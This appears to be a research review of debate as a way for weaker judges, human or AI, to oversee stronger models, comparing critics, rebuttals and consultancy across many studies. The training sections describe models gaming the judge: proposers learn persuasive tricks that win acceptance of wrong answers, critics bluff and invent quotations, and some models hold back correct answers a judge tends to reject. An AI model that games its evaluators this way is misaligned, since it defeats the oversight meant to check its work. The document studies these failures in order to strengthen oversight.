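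Judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop is unavoidable because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's superior judgement and that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also doubted that the protocol was adversarial debate and called it a "scaffolded grader".

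Two further conditions would help to separate these explanations. In one, the judge would see whether the critic agrees with the solution but not the critic's reasons. In the other, the critic would list likely errors and useful test cases after reading the problem but before seeing the solution. If judges did as well with the verdict alone as with the full critique, the critic's arguments would not be helping. If they did as well with the list written in advance, the arguments might help, but not because they reply directly to the solution.

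### Two consultants who may agree

Elasky and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with two independent consultants to check whether debate helped only because it used more computing power. Each consultant wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's work, and the judge gave a separate verdict on each program.

For the larger Qwen models, macro-F1 was 0.717 with two consultants and 0.695 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the smaller Qwen models, it was 0.694 with two consultants and 0.638 with one, a statistically significant difference.

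This can be reconciled with Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, where double consultancy achieved most of debate's gain. Their consultants defended opposing answers, exactly one of which was correct, so an argument for one was also an argument against the other.

Elasky and colleagues' two consultants were copies of the same model and could take the same approach. The larger Qwen model solves about 74% of these problems, so both programs were often correct, but they could also contain the same mistake. Even when the programs differed, the judge couldn't conclude that one was wrong, because many different programs can solve the same problem. Neither consultant had any reason to look for errors in the other's program.

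The second consultant therefore added advocacy but not necessarily a second side. The test shows that the extra text and computing power don't explain debate's advantage on the code problems. It provides little evidence on whether two opposing cases would help without replies. Elasky and colleagues did not run the test on the puzzles.

### When a critic helps

All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, as models often are, but two of the pairings still gained nothing from a critic. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

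To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' responses and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing a program or deriving a puzzle's rule. The percentages below cover only correct verdicts. The critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their errors.

| Debater and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, solution alone | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: solution and critique | Judge checked: full debate |
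|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The first three critics were clearly better than their judges, and those judges nearly always did some checking. The other two critics were no better than their judges, or worse, and those judges checked much less once a critic was involved. Since the same two pairings lacked both a stronger critic and regular checking by the judge, the comparison can't show whether either matters more.

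Another test separately supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen models' solutions, critiques and speeches, but replaced the judge with the stronger model that had written them. The new judge scored 0.80 with the solution alone, while the old judge scored 0.66. Both scored 0.85 with the critique. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 to 3.3 points because the stronger judge needed less help.

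The evidence about checking is weaker because no person has verified Claude Opus's classifications and some judges may have had little to check. In the one gpt-oss debate that Elasky and colleagues published in full, the critic's initial position was only the word "disagree." If this was typical, it could explain why the gpt-oss judge checked only 16% of the time when it saw just the solution and the critique.

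That debate also gives reason to doubt that the judge failed to use good criticism. The critic was right to disagree with the proposer's program, which was wrong, but it attacked a formula that does not appear in the program and then gave the proposer's own formula as the correct one. The judge noticed that the critic had misdescribed the program, dismissed the objection, and accepted the faulty program. A better critic might have helped this judge more than a greater willingness to check.

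A debate about one puzzle shows how a critique can help even if the critic reaches the wrong conclusion. The task was to extend a 10-by-10 pattern to a 20-by-20 grid. Opus 4.6 proposed a grid with 165 wrong cells, in which the original pattern appeared in both the top left and the bottom right.

In consultancy, the judge noticed both copies but took them as part of the expected pattern, and accepted the grid. In debate, the critic objected that the bottom-right corner was not a copy in the only example of the same size. It then found another example with a copy in that corner, dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge reconsidered the copies and concluded that each of the five examples contained the original pattern exactly once. It rejected the proposed grid and also marked the critic wrong.

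The critique helped in this case by pointing out a feature that the judge could check, so the judge wasn't just copying the critic's verdict. The later speeches pointed out no other such feature, since the proposer and critic spent them agreeing with each other.

### Prompts, other tasks and training

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule about when critics help. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in all five, so they may have shared blind spots that a critic from another family would not have.

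The size of the benefit depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. Removing this advice raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 but made little difference in debate. About half of debate's original 14-point lead therefore came from the original prompt lowering the consultancy score. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. For gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered scores in every format.

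In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added results for competition mathematics. For the larger Qwen models, macro-F1 was 0.64 with the solution alone, 0.71 with a critique and 0.69 with a full debate. For gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 with the solution alone, so debate only avoided the harm that the proposer's one-sided defence did in consultancy. Mathematics is also an awkward test of criticism, because the judge assesses only the final answer and a critic could expose a real error in the working of a correct one. Elasky and colleagues had noted in the first version of their post that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

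Debate has done worse with other models and tasks. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested smaller GPT-5 and Qwen models and found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did especially badly when two debaters each proposed a program and both programs were wrong. The GPT-5 judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after these debates, compared with 62% after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections led the judge to assume one of them must be right. The three researchers later attributed the judge's tendency to accept wrong programs largely to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in that set of problems, and used a different set for the May experiments.

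None of these experiments used trained debaters. As a rough substitute for training, a debater in the February study wrote four versions of each speech and used the one that scored best. On an earlier set of ARC puzzles, this raised the GPT-5 judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debates with one proposer and a critic, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Later speeches that don't help when debaters are untrained might therefore become useful with training, as the rebuttal turn did in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments with a weakened judge.

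## Experiments with human judges

Some of the AI judges described so far overlooked correct objections, so replies might help people more than they helped those judges. Two studies from 2022 come closest to testing this. In both, people wrote and judged the arguments. The first study had no replies, and the second added a counterargument to each side. Judges who read the arguments, with or without counterarguments, were no more accurate than judges who saw only quotations.

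### Arguments for both answers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 professional writers to read stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for assigned answers. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. For every question, the judge saw an argument for the correct answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, and neither argument responded to the other. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

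The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look through the whole story. One condition gave them only the story, a second added the quotations for both answers, and a third added the arguments as well.

The quotations improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Depending on how the wrong answer was chosen, accuracy was 62–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments.

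Judges who saw only the quotations already had evidence for each answer, so the experiment tested whether explanations add anything to two-sided evidence, and found that they did not. The quotations did help, which gives some support to two-sidedness. However, clicking on a quotation also took the judge to that part of the story, and no condition offered quotations for only one answer, so the judges may have benefited just from knowing where to look.

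Many judges probably paid little attention to the arguments. The median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds without them, although most people would need more than half a minute to read two arguments of the maximum length. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

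Parrish and colleagues thought the lack of replies might be to blame.

### Adding counterarguments

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with hired writers. Each writer saw the existing arguments for both answers, wrote a counterargument to one of them and could add further quotations.

In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the counterarguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. The average quality rating was above 7 out of 10 for both. Poor rebuttals may explain why replies added so little in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, but they are a less likely explanation here.

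Even a good reply may add little. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer has bounty hunters in place of the masters. The opening argument for the correct answer already includes the point that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The counterargument repeats this point and adds a quotation in which the ship says its masters want to question and examine the passengers. The quotation is useful, but the writer of the opening argument could have included it.

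The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, again with access to the story. They judged some questions twice, first with the opening material and then after the counterarguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with only the quotations from both rounds.

Judges could also abstain. The bonuses at first made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. The table shows how often judges were right when they answered, calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect responses.

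| Abstaining pays below | Material | Quotations only | Quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% certainty | Opening | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| 60% certainty | Opening and counterarguments | 81.0% | 77.7% |
| 75% certainty | Opening | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 75% certainty | Opening and counterarguments | 83.0% | 82.9% |

The second round changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the change was about the same whether judges read the counterarguments or only the accompanying quotations. No differences between conditions were significant. With only 16 judges, the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but a large benefit from replies is unlikely in this setting.

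However, advocates had little to do in this setting. The researchers had selected judges who were good at answering the questions when they could read the story, and these judges could check disputed passages themselves.

### Debates between people

A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help human judges. They hid the story from the judge and removed the time limit. Between rounds, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

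Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with samples of this size, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

More evidence cannot explain debate's lead, because judges saw less evidence in debates than in consultancies. The two debaters together quoted an average of 362 characters of new material per round, compared with 402 for a consultant, although the limits were the same. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. Over a whole session, judges in debates saw 61% as much quoted text as judges in consultancies.

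Quotations made up about 40% of what consultants wrote and 27% of what debaters wrote. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed more quotations because judges had no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent had a chance to refute it and did not.

If so, the opportunity to reply helps the judge even when a debater doesn't use it. Double consultancy would lose this benefit, because an advocate can't be expected to refute a claim it has never seen. But two-sidedness could also explain why judges needed less evidence, since a judge may learn less from a fourth quotation supporting one answer than from a first quotation supporting the other.

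### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict, and could assign it more than one. Going by the percentages, there were about 25 wrong verdicts in consultancy and 24 in debate.

| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | |
| Honest advocate did not use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
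| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest advocate | 20% | 38% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 4% | 8% |

The most common problem in consultancy was that the judge never saw the decisive evidence. A second advocate could have provided it in an opening speech, without rebutting anything. Judges themselves tried to make up for the missing opponent. In feedback sessions, participants recommended presenting the consultant with a possible case for the other answer and asking for evidence against that case.

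In debate, failing to use good evidence was about twice as common a cause as failing to respond to the opponent. This again suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than rebuttal, at least on this task. The two failures can overlap, because the best reply is often a quotation that the debater should have found.

The debates that ended early are better evidence for rebuttal. Opening statements were simultaneous, so a judge who stopped after one round had read no replies. Michael and colleagues therefore recommend making judges wait for at least one more round. Testing whether this would help requires comparing how often wrong and correct verdicts came after one round. If a quarter of the correct verdicts also came then, stopping early was probably not the problem.

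### When GPT-4 wrote the speeches

Debate's advantage disappeared when Michael and colleagues replaced the human advocates with GPT-4. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of its quotations in debates repeated earlier ones, compared with 3% for people. On a five-point scale, judges rated GPT-4 1.6 for engaging with its opponent's arguments and rated people 2.5. The ratings for quality of evidence were closer, at 2.2 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for people. Debate may have lost its advantage because the debaters hardly answered each other.

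Compared with the sessions that used human debaters and consultants, accuracy with GPT-4 was six points lower in debate and six points higher in consultancy, so only half of the change in the gap between them came from debate. Consultancy accuracy rose largely because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 74% of the time when the AI consultant was honest and 87% when it was dishonest, compared with 60% when a dishonest consultant was human. With so few sessions, these results are also compatible with a moderate advantage for debate.

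Khan and colleagues did find an advantage for debate when the debaters were AIs. Their 21 human judges could not see the stories either. The judges were right 88% of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo and 78% of the time after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

### Which change made debate work

Michael and colleagues offered several reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not. In the Parrish study, the writers produced at most one argument and one counterargument for each side and never had to defend their claims against further criticism. The judges could not ask questions, and they may have paid little attention to the writers because they could learn a lot by skimming the story.

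Khan and colleagues' experiment weakens two of these reasons. Judges who read a finished transcript were as accurate as those who could question the debaters after each round. The debates also stopped after three rounds, so debaters could make claims in their last speeches without having to defend them, yet judges were still ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

The hidden story is still a plausible reason, because debate also helped Kenton and colleagues' AI judges more when the judges could not read the source text.

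The choice of baseline may matter just as much. Parrish and colleagues tested arguments against a baseline of quotations for both answers, whereas the later studies tested debate against a consultant who defended only one. Arguments added little in the earlier comparison and debate won easily in the later one, as we would expect if judges benefit mainly from seeing the evidence for each answer.

### What the judges reported

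Khan and colleagues surveyed their 21 judges during the pilot experiments, and 16 responded. Thirteen said they mostly relied on quotations. None said they usually decided after the first round, and seven thought more than three rounds would be useful.

The judges' reliance on quotations fits the two-sidedness explanation, because opening speeches can already supply quotations. Their answers about rounds suggest that later speeches were useful too. But those speeches contained new quotations as well as replies, and judges who wait until the end may still choose the answer they favoured at the start. AI judges in the same study were most accurate after one or two rounds. Khan and colleagues did not run a similar test with people, so it is unclear whether the human judges needed the later rounds or only felt they did.

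The causes of wrong verdicts were similar to those in Michael and colleagues' study. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% that debater had not responded adequately to the opponent. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

One pilot experiment used instructions that encouraged more conflict between the debaters. Across all the pilots and the final test with GPT-4 models, judges who read finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time, so the extra conflict made no obvious difference. The comparison is rough because each experiment used different questions.

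### Reading both cases before questioning an AI

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something closer to double consultancy. They asked 192 people four difficult questions each, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned an AI model and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its own answer was correct for three of each person's four questions.

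Half the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Unlike judges in double consultancy, they could then ask the model about both arguments, so they may have received something like a rebuttal.

Participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. Reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved between their first and final answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

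The arguments seem to have helped on questions that the model got wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that participants who had read both cases were significantly more accurate on those questions. These participants also moved less towards the model's answer in general. If the whole four-point difference in overall accuracy came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, accuracy on them rose by about 16 points.

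Kenton and colleagues found a similar result with AI judges, which did better in debate than in open consultancy when the AI they were judging chose the wrong answer. This benefit has little effect on average accuracy when that AI is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues' second study tested a different kind of help, a list of points to check that an AI model had written about its own answer. All participants read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, but only one group received the list. Like a critique, the list could direct people to an error, but it did not argue that the answer was wrong. For each wrong answer, experts thought at least one suggestion would probably help. The group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%.

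### Judges who already have an opinion

Questions about science-fiction stories avoid a problem debate would often face in practice, that judges may have opinions before they hear any arguments. Two recent studies compared debate with consultancy on questions of this kind. Neither removed the replies for human judges, so they cannot separate the effects of two-sidedness and rebuttal, but they show more clearly how a lone advocate misleads people.

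In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one consultant. Judges could ask questions in both formats. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each.

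| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups of judges. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges, because consultants made them less accurate. These judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

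When judges from either group started with the correct answer and a consultant argued against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. In a debate, another debater would have defended that answer, which might have helped judges keep it even if the debaters never replied to each other.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the speeches. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, but the percentages imply that only about 92 judged ordinary debates and 80 judged consultancies. Each person judged only one session.

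Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debate, a significant improvement, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% in consultancy. The increase probably exaggerates the benefit of debate, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower, and judges who had guessed badly the first time would get closer to 50% just by guessing again. About 53 of the 92 judges were right after the debate, which is not significantly better than chance. The final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

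Another group of about 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. For example, they might read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who judged the claim they had read about. If debate helped through rebuttals of specific points, this group should have been less accurate. The result fits better with judges learning from two opposing accounts of the whole topic. But this is weak evidence, because the true difference between the groups could be as large as 15 percentage points in either direction.

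### Could a second case account for the gains?

The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how well these judges would have done with two separate cases and no replies. The estimate requires the judges' accuracy with honest consultants and, separately, with dishonest ones.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. They therefore accepted 84% of correct cases and 63% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.67. With that d′, judges who compared a correct case with a wrong one would be right about 68% of the time, because their bias toward accepting a case would apply equally to both. In the actual debates, they were right 70% of the time.

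| Experiment | Right with honest consultant | Right with dishonest consultant | Predicted for two separate cases | Actual result in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | 88% | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 89% | 67% | 88% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 84% | 37% | 68% | 70% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advocates | 74% | 87% | 89% | 78% |

Some of the consultancy figures are estimates. The 88% in the first row is based on the assumption that half of the consultants were honest. The second row is based on the same assumption, and only 74% of the errors are attributed to dishonest consultants. Those are the errors where the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

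In the first three rows, a second case without any replies would be enough to explain all or nearly all of debate's advantage. In the last row, the model predicts 11 points more than the judges achieved, which is a reason not to trust it too much. When GPT-4 had to defend a wrong answer as a consultant, it often revealed that the answer was wrong. Judges may have found this harder to notice in a debate, where they had to divide their questions between two debaters.

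The other predictions may also be too high. The model assumes that a debater's case is as informative as a consultant's, although the debater had half as much space. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges also brought the same prior beliefs to both cases, so their impressions of the two would not have been independent. If two separate cases would have produced lower accuracy than the table suggests, replies could explain the rest of the judges' accuracy in debates.

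## Training experiments that add a critic and then a rebuttal

Most of the experiments so far used advocates that were not trained to persuade the judge. Training can change the outcome, because a judge that handles untrained advocates well may still be vulnerable to judge hacking.

Suppose a judge normally accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, but accepts 95% of wrong solutions written in one style. If an untrained model uses that style once in a thousand attempts, the judge's accuracy barely drops. During training, though, wrong solutions in that style earn more reward on average than correct ones, so the model uses the style more and more, and the judge's verdicts become nearly useless even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

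*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that models trained against judges without reference answers learn to give the wrong answers those judges accept. It also describes models that don't give correct answers they are able to produce, because the judge tended to reject answers of that kind. A panel of judges doesn't solve this second problem if its members tend to reject the same correct answers.

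An opponent could protect the judge by pointing out errors, but training also rewards the opponent for persuasion, so it may learn to talk the judge out of correct answers.

### Mathematics problems and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of what a critic and a rebuttal each add during training. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Each problem has a known final answer, which they used to measure progress but not to reward the debaters.

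The model in training was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline protocol, a proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. The second protocol adds a critic, who reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. The third also lets the proposer rebut the critique. One model plays both proposer and critic and learns from both roles, but its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other role and from the judge.

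The judge votes eight times on each debate. If it votes six times to accept the solution, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore earns more with each vote to reject the solution, even when the solution is correct.

As in the earlier experiments with critics, only the later turn, here the rebuttal, can show what replies add once both sides have spoken.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

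Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to track how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. The MCC is calculated from four counts: correct solutions the judge accepts (TP), wrong ones it rejects (TN), wrong ones it accepts (FP) and correct ones it rejects (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.52. A judge who accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 90% of the wrong ones is still right 66% of the time, but has an MCC of 0.

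Like macro-F1, the MCC is low when a judge accepts nearly everything, even as training makes more of the solutions correct. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC as judge hacking. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions.

### What the critic changed

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. In a separate run that rewarded the model for matching the true answers, the peak was 77.3%. The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on an AI judge's rewards and training on the true answers.

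The two-point difference is fairly well supported but small. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledged that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They did three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true answers.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

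The proposer trained without a critic learned to make its solutions seem correct in ways unrelated to mathematics. One such trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one of the problems, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the letters typed after lunch. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type some of the others before it arrives. The proposer then repeatedly said that its reasoning was sound. The judge restated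 the argument, including the assumption, and accepted it.

A debate from the same study shows what a critic can add. The problem was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and the proposer answered about 15.86. It had relied on a condition that the three numbers must satisfy, but meeting that condition doesn't guarantee that such numbers exist. The critic pointed out that, at the supposed minimum, the equation whose solutions should be the three numbers has only one real solution instead of three, so the expression can't reach that value. The judge ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

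This objection is fully a direct reply. It attacks a step that another solver might never have taken, so a critic could not have prepared it without reading the solution.

Tricks for persuading the judge may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills apply to particular kinds of question. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer's accuracy on new problems fell more than its ability to persuade the judge.

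The debate runs used different training settings, which weakens the comparison. To keep training stable with two roles, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its normal value, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning could explain some of the apparent stability, since it leaves the proposer less time to discover tricks. However, matches between neighbouring versions of the two roles suggest that the proposer stopped improving after about 40% of the training and the critic after about 25%, so the debate runs had probably levelled off. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would give a cleaner comparison.

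### When the rebuttal helped

Preliminary training experiments with the standard judge found no advantage in adding a rebuttal. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that without training, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Kenton and colleagues think the rebuttal had little to improve because the critique had already kept the judge's performance steady.

They then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so the judge could no longer work through most problems by itself and had to rely more on the debaters.

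| Judge | Solution alone | Solution and critique | Solution, critique and rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Hacked | Stable for much longer | No further gain |
| Weakened | Hacked fastest | Better, but less stable than the standard judge | Most stable of the three |

Setups with more stable judges produced more accurate proposers. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate, so how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

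Judging from the debates, a reply seems to have become useful because the critic often bluffed when only it could respond to the solution. For example, it invented quotations from the proposer or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. Direct rebuttal is supposed to let the proposer answer such claims, for instance by saying that a quotation is false.

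The rebuttals weren't carefully argued, though. Proposers accused the critic and wrote in bold and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues noticed that the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, so two emphatic, contradictory claims may have prompted it to check for itself. The rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word and the judge more text from a stronger model. Researchers could test these explanations by having the proposer write a second statement of the same length without seeing the critique. If that worked equally well, responding to the critique would not explain the gain.

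Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a rebuttal can help during training. It also fits the expectation that replies matter more when the judge can't settle the question alone.

### Two solutions without a critic

Kenton and colleagues also tried a setup without a critic, in which the judge compared two solutions from separate attempts by the same model and picked the better one. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. Seeing a correct solution might have kept the judge from being persuaded by a wrong one.

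The model learned to hack the judge faster than in a baseline with the same number of judgements. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Comparing solutions directly turned those preferences into a stronger training signal, because even a slight preference could decide the whole reward.

The two solutions didn't necessarily represent two sides, so this result is weaker evidence against two-sidedness than it looks. Both solutions could be right or share the same error, as could the two independent consultants in Elasky and colleagues' coding test. The result shows that rivalry between solutions isn't enough, but it leaves open what would happen if two advocates had to defend opposing answers without replying to each other.

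Arnesen and colleagues came closer to testing that with their one-turn debates, where training against an opponent helped even without replies. But their training was much lighter, so it may not have optimized against the judge enough to reveal hacking.

The researchers also required the proposer to write short, numbered steps so that the judge could check them one by one, but this failed too. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the model spent effort on the format instead of the mathematics.

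### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments without word limits, the judge tended to favour longer criticism whatever its quality, and the critic's messages grew until it won on almost every problem. A proposer can't learn much if the judge rejects nearly everything it writes, and Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the experiment that accuracy collapsed during training.

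They dealt with this by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. All three limits led to similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed about the same.

The critic has an advantage partly because it goes second. It can look for the most effective attack on a particular solution, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. This pressure can be useful because it forces the proposer to be convincing from the start. But limiting the length of the critique to keep it from overwhelming the judge also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

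Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference because training rewarded rejections. In most runs, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to argue against every solution.

### Choosing the best of many samples

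Training runs take a lot of compute, which limits how many protocols researchers can compare. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, tested a substitute that takes less compute. It generated many solutions to each question and selected those the judge rated highest, instead of updating a model.

Suppose a judge gives a wrong program a 90% chance of being correct and a correct program an 80% chance. Selecting the program with the higher score picks the wrong one. If critiques lower the scores to 30% and 70%, it picks the correct one. Stronger selection may then lead to more correct solutions, or only to more persuasive ones.

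The method, called best-of-n, draws n solutions from a pool and keeps the one with the highest score. In a pool of N solutions, it picks the one ranked r from the bottom with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% if the choice were random. A larger n puts more pressure on the judge, because selection then favours the solutions the judge rates highest more strongly.

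Arcadia Alignment applied the same method to the critic, but kept the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest protocol, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced about 52,500 responses per question and cost roughly $500 per question. In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the responses and a smaller Qwen model judged them.

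Selecting solutions to programming problems without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered the solutions' accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC coloured-grid puzzles, although these came from an earlier and easier set than the one Elasky and colleagues used.

The results differed for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A critique reduced judge hacking, but adding a rebuttal made the selected proofs less accurate, and the judge accepted more of them. The rebuttals apparently helped faulty proofs more than correct ones. If these debaters often missed the errors, this would fit the prediction that replies help least with such arguments when nobody can find the flaws.

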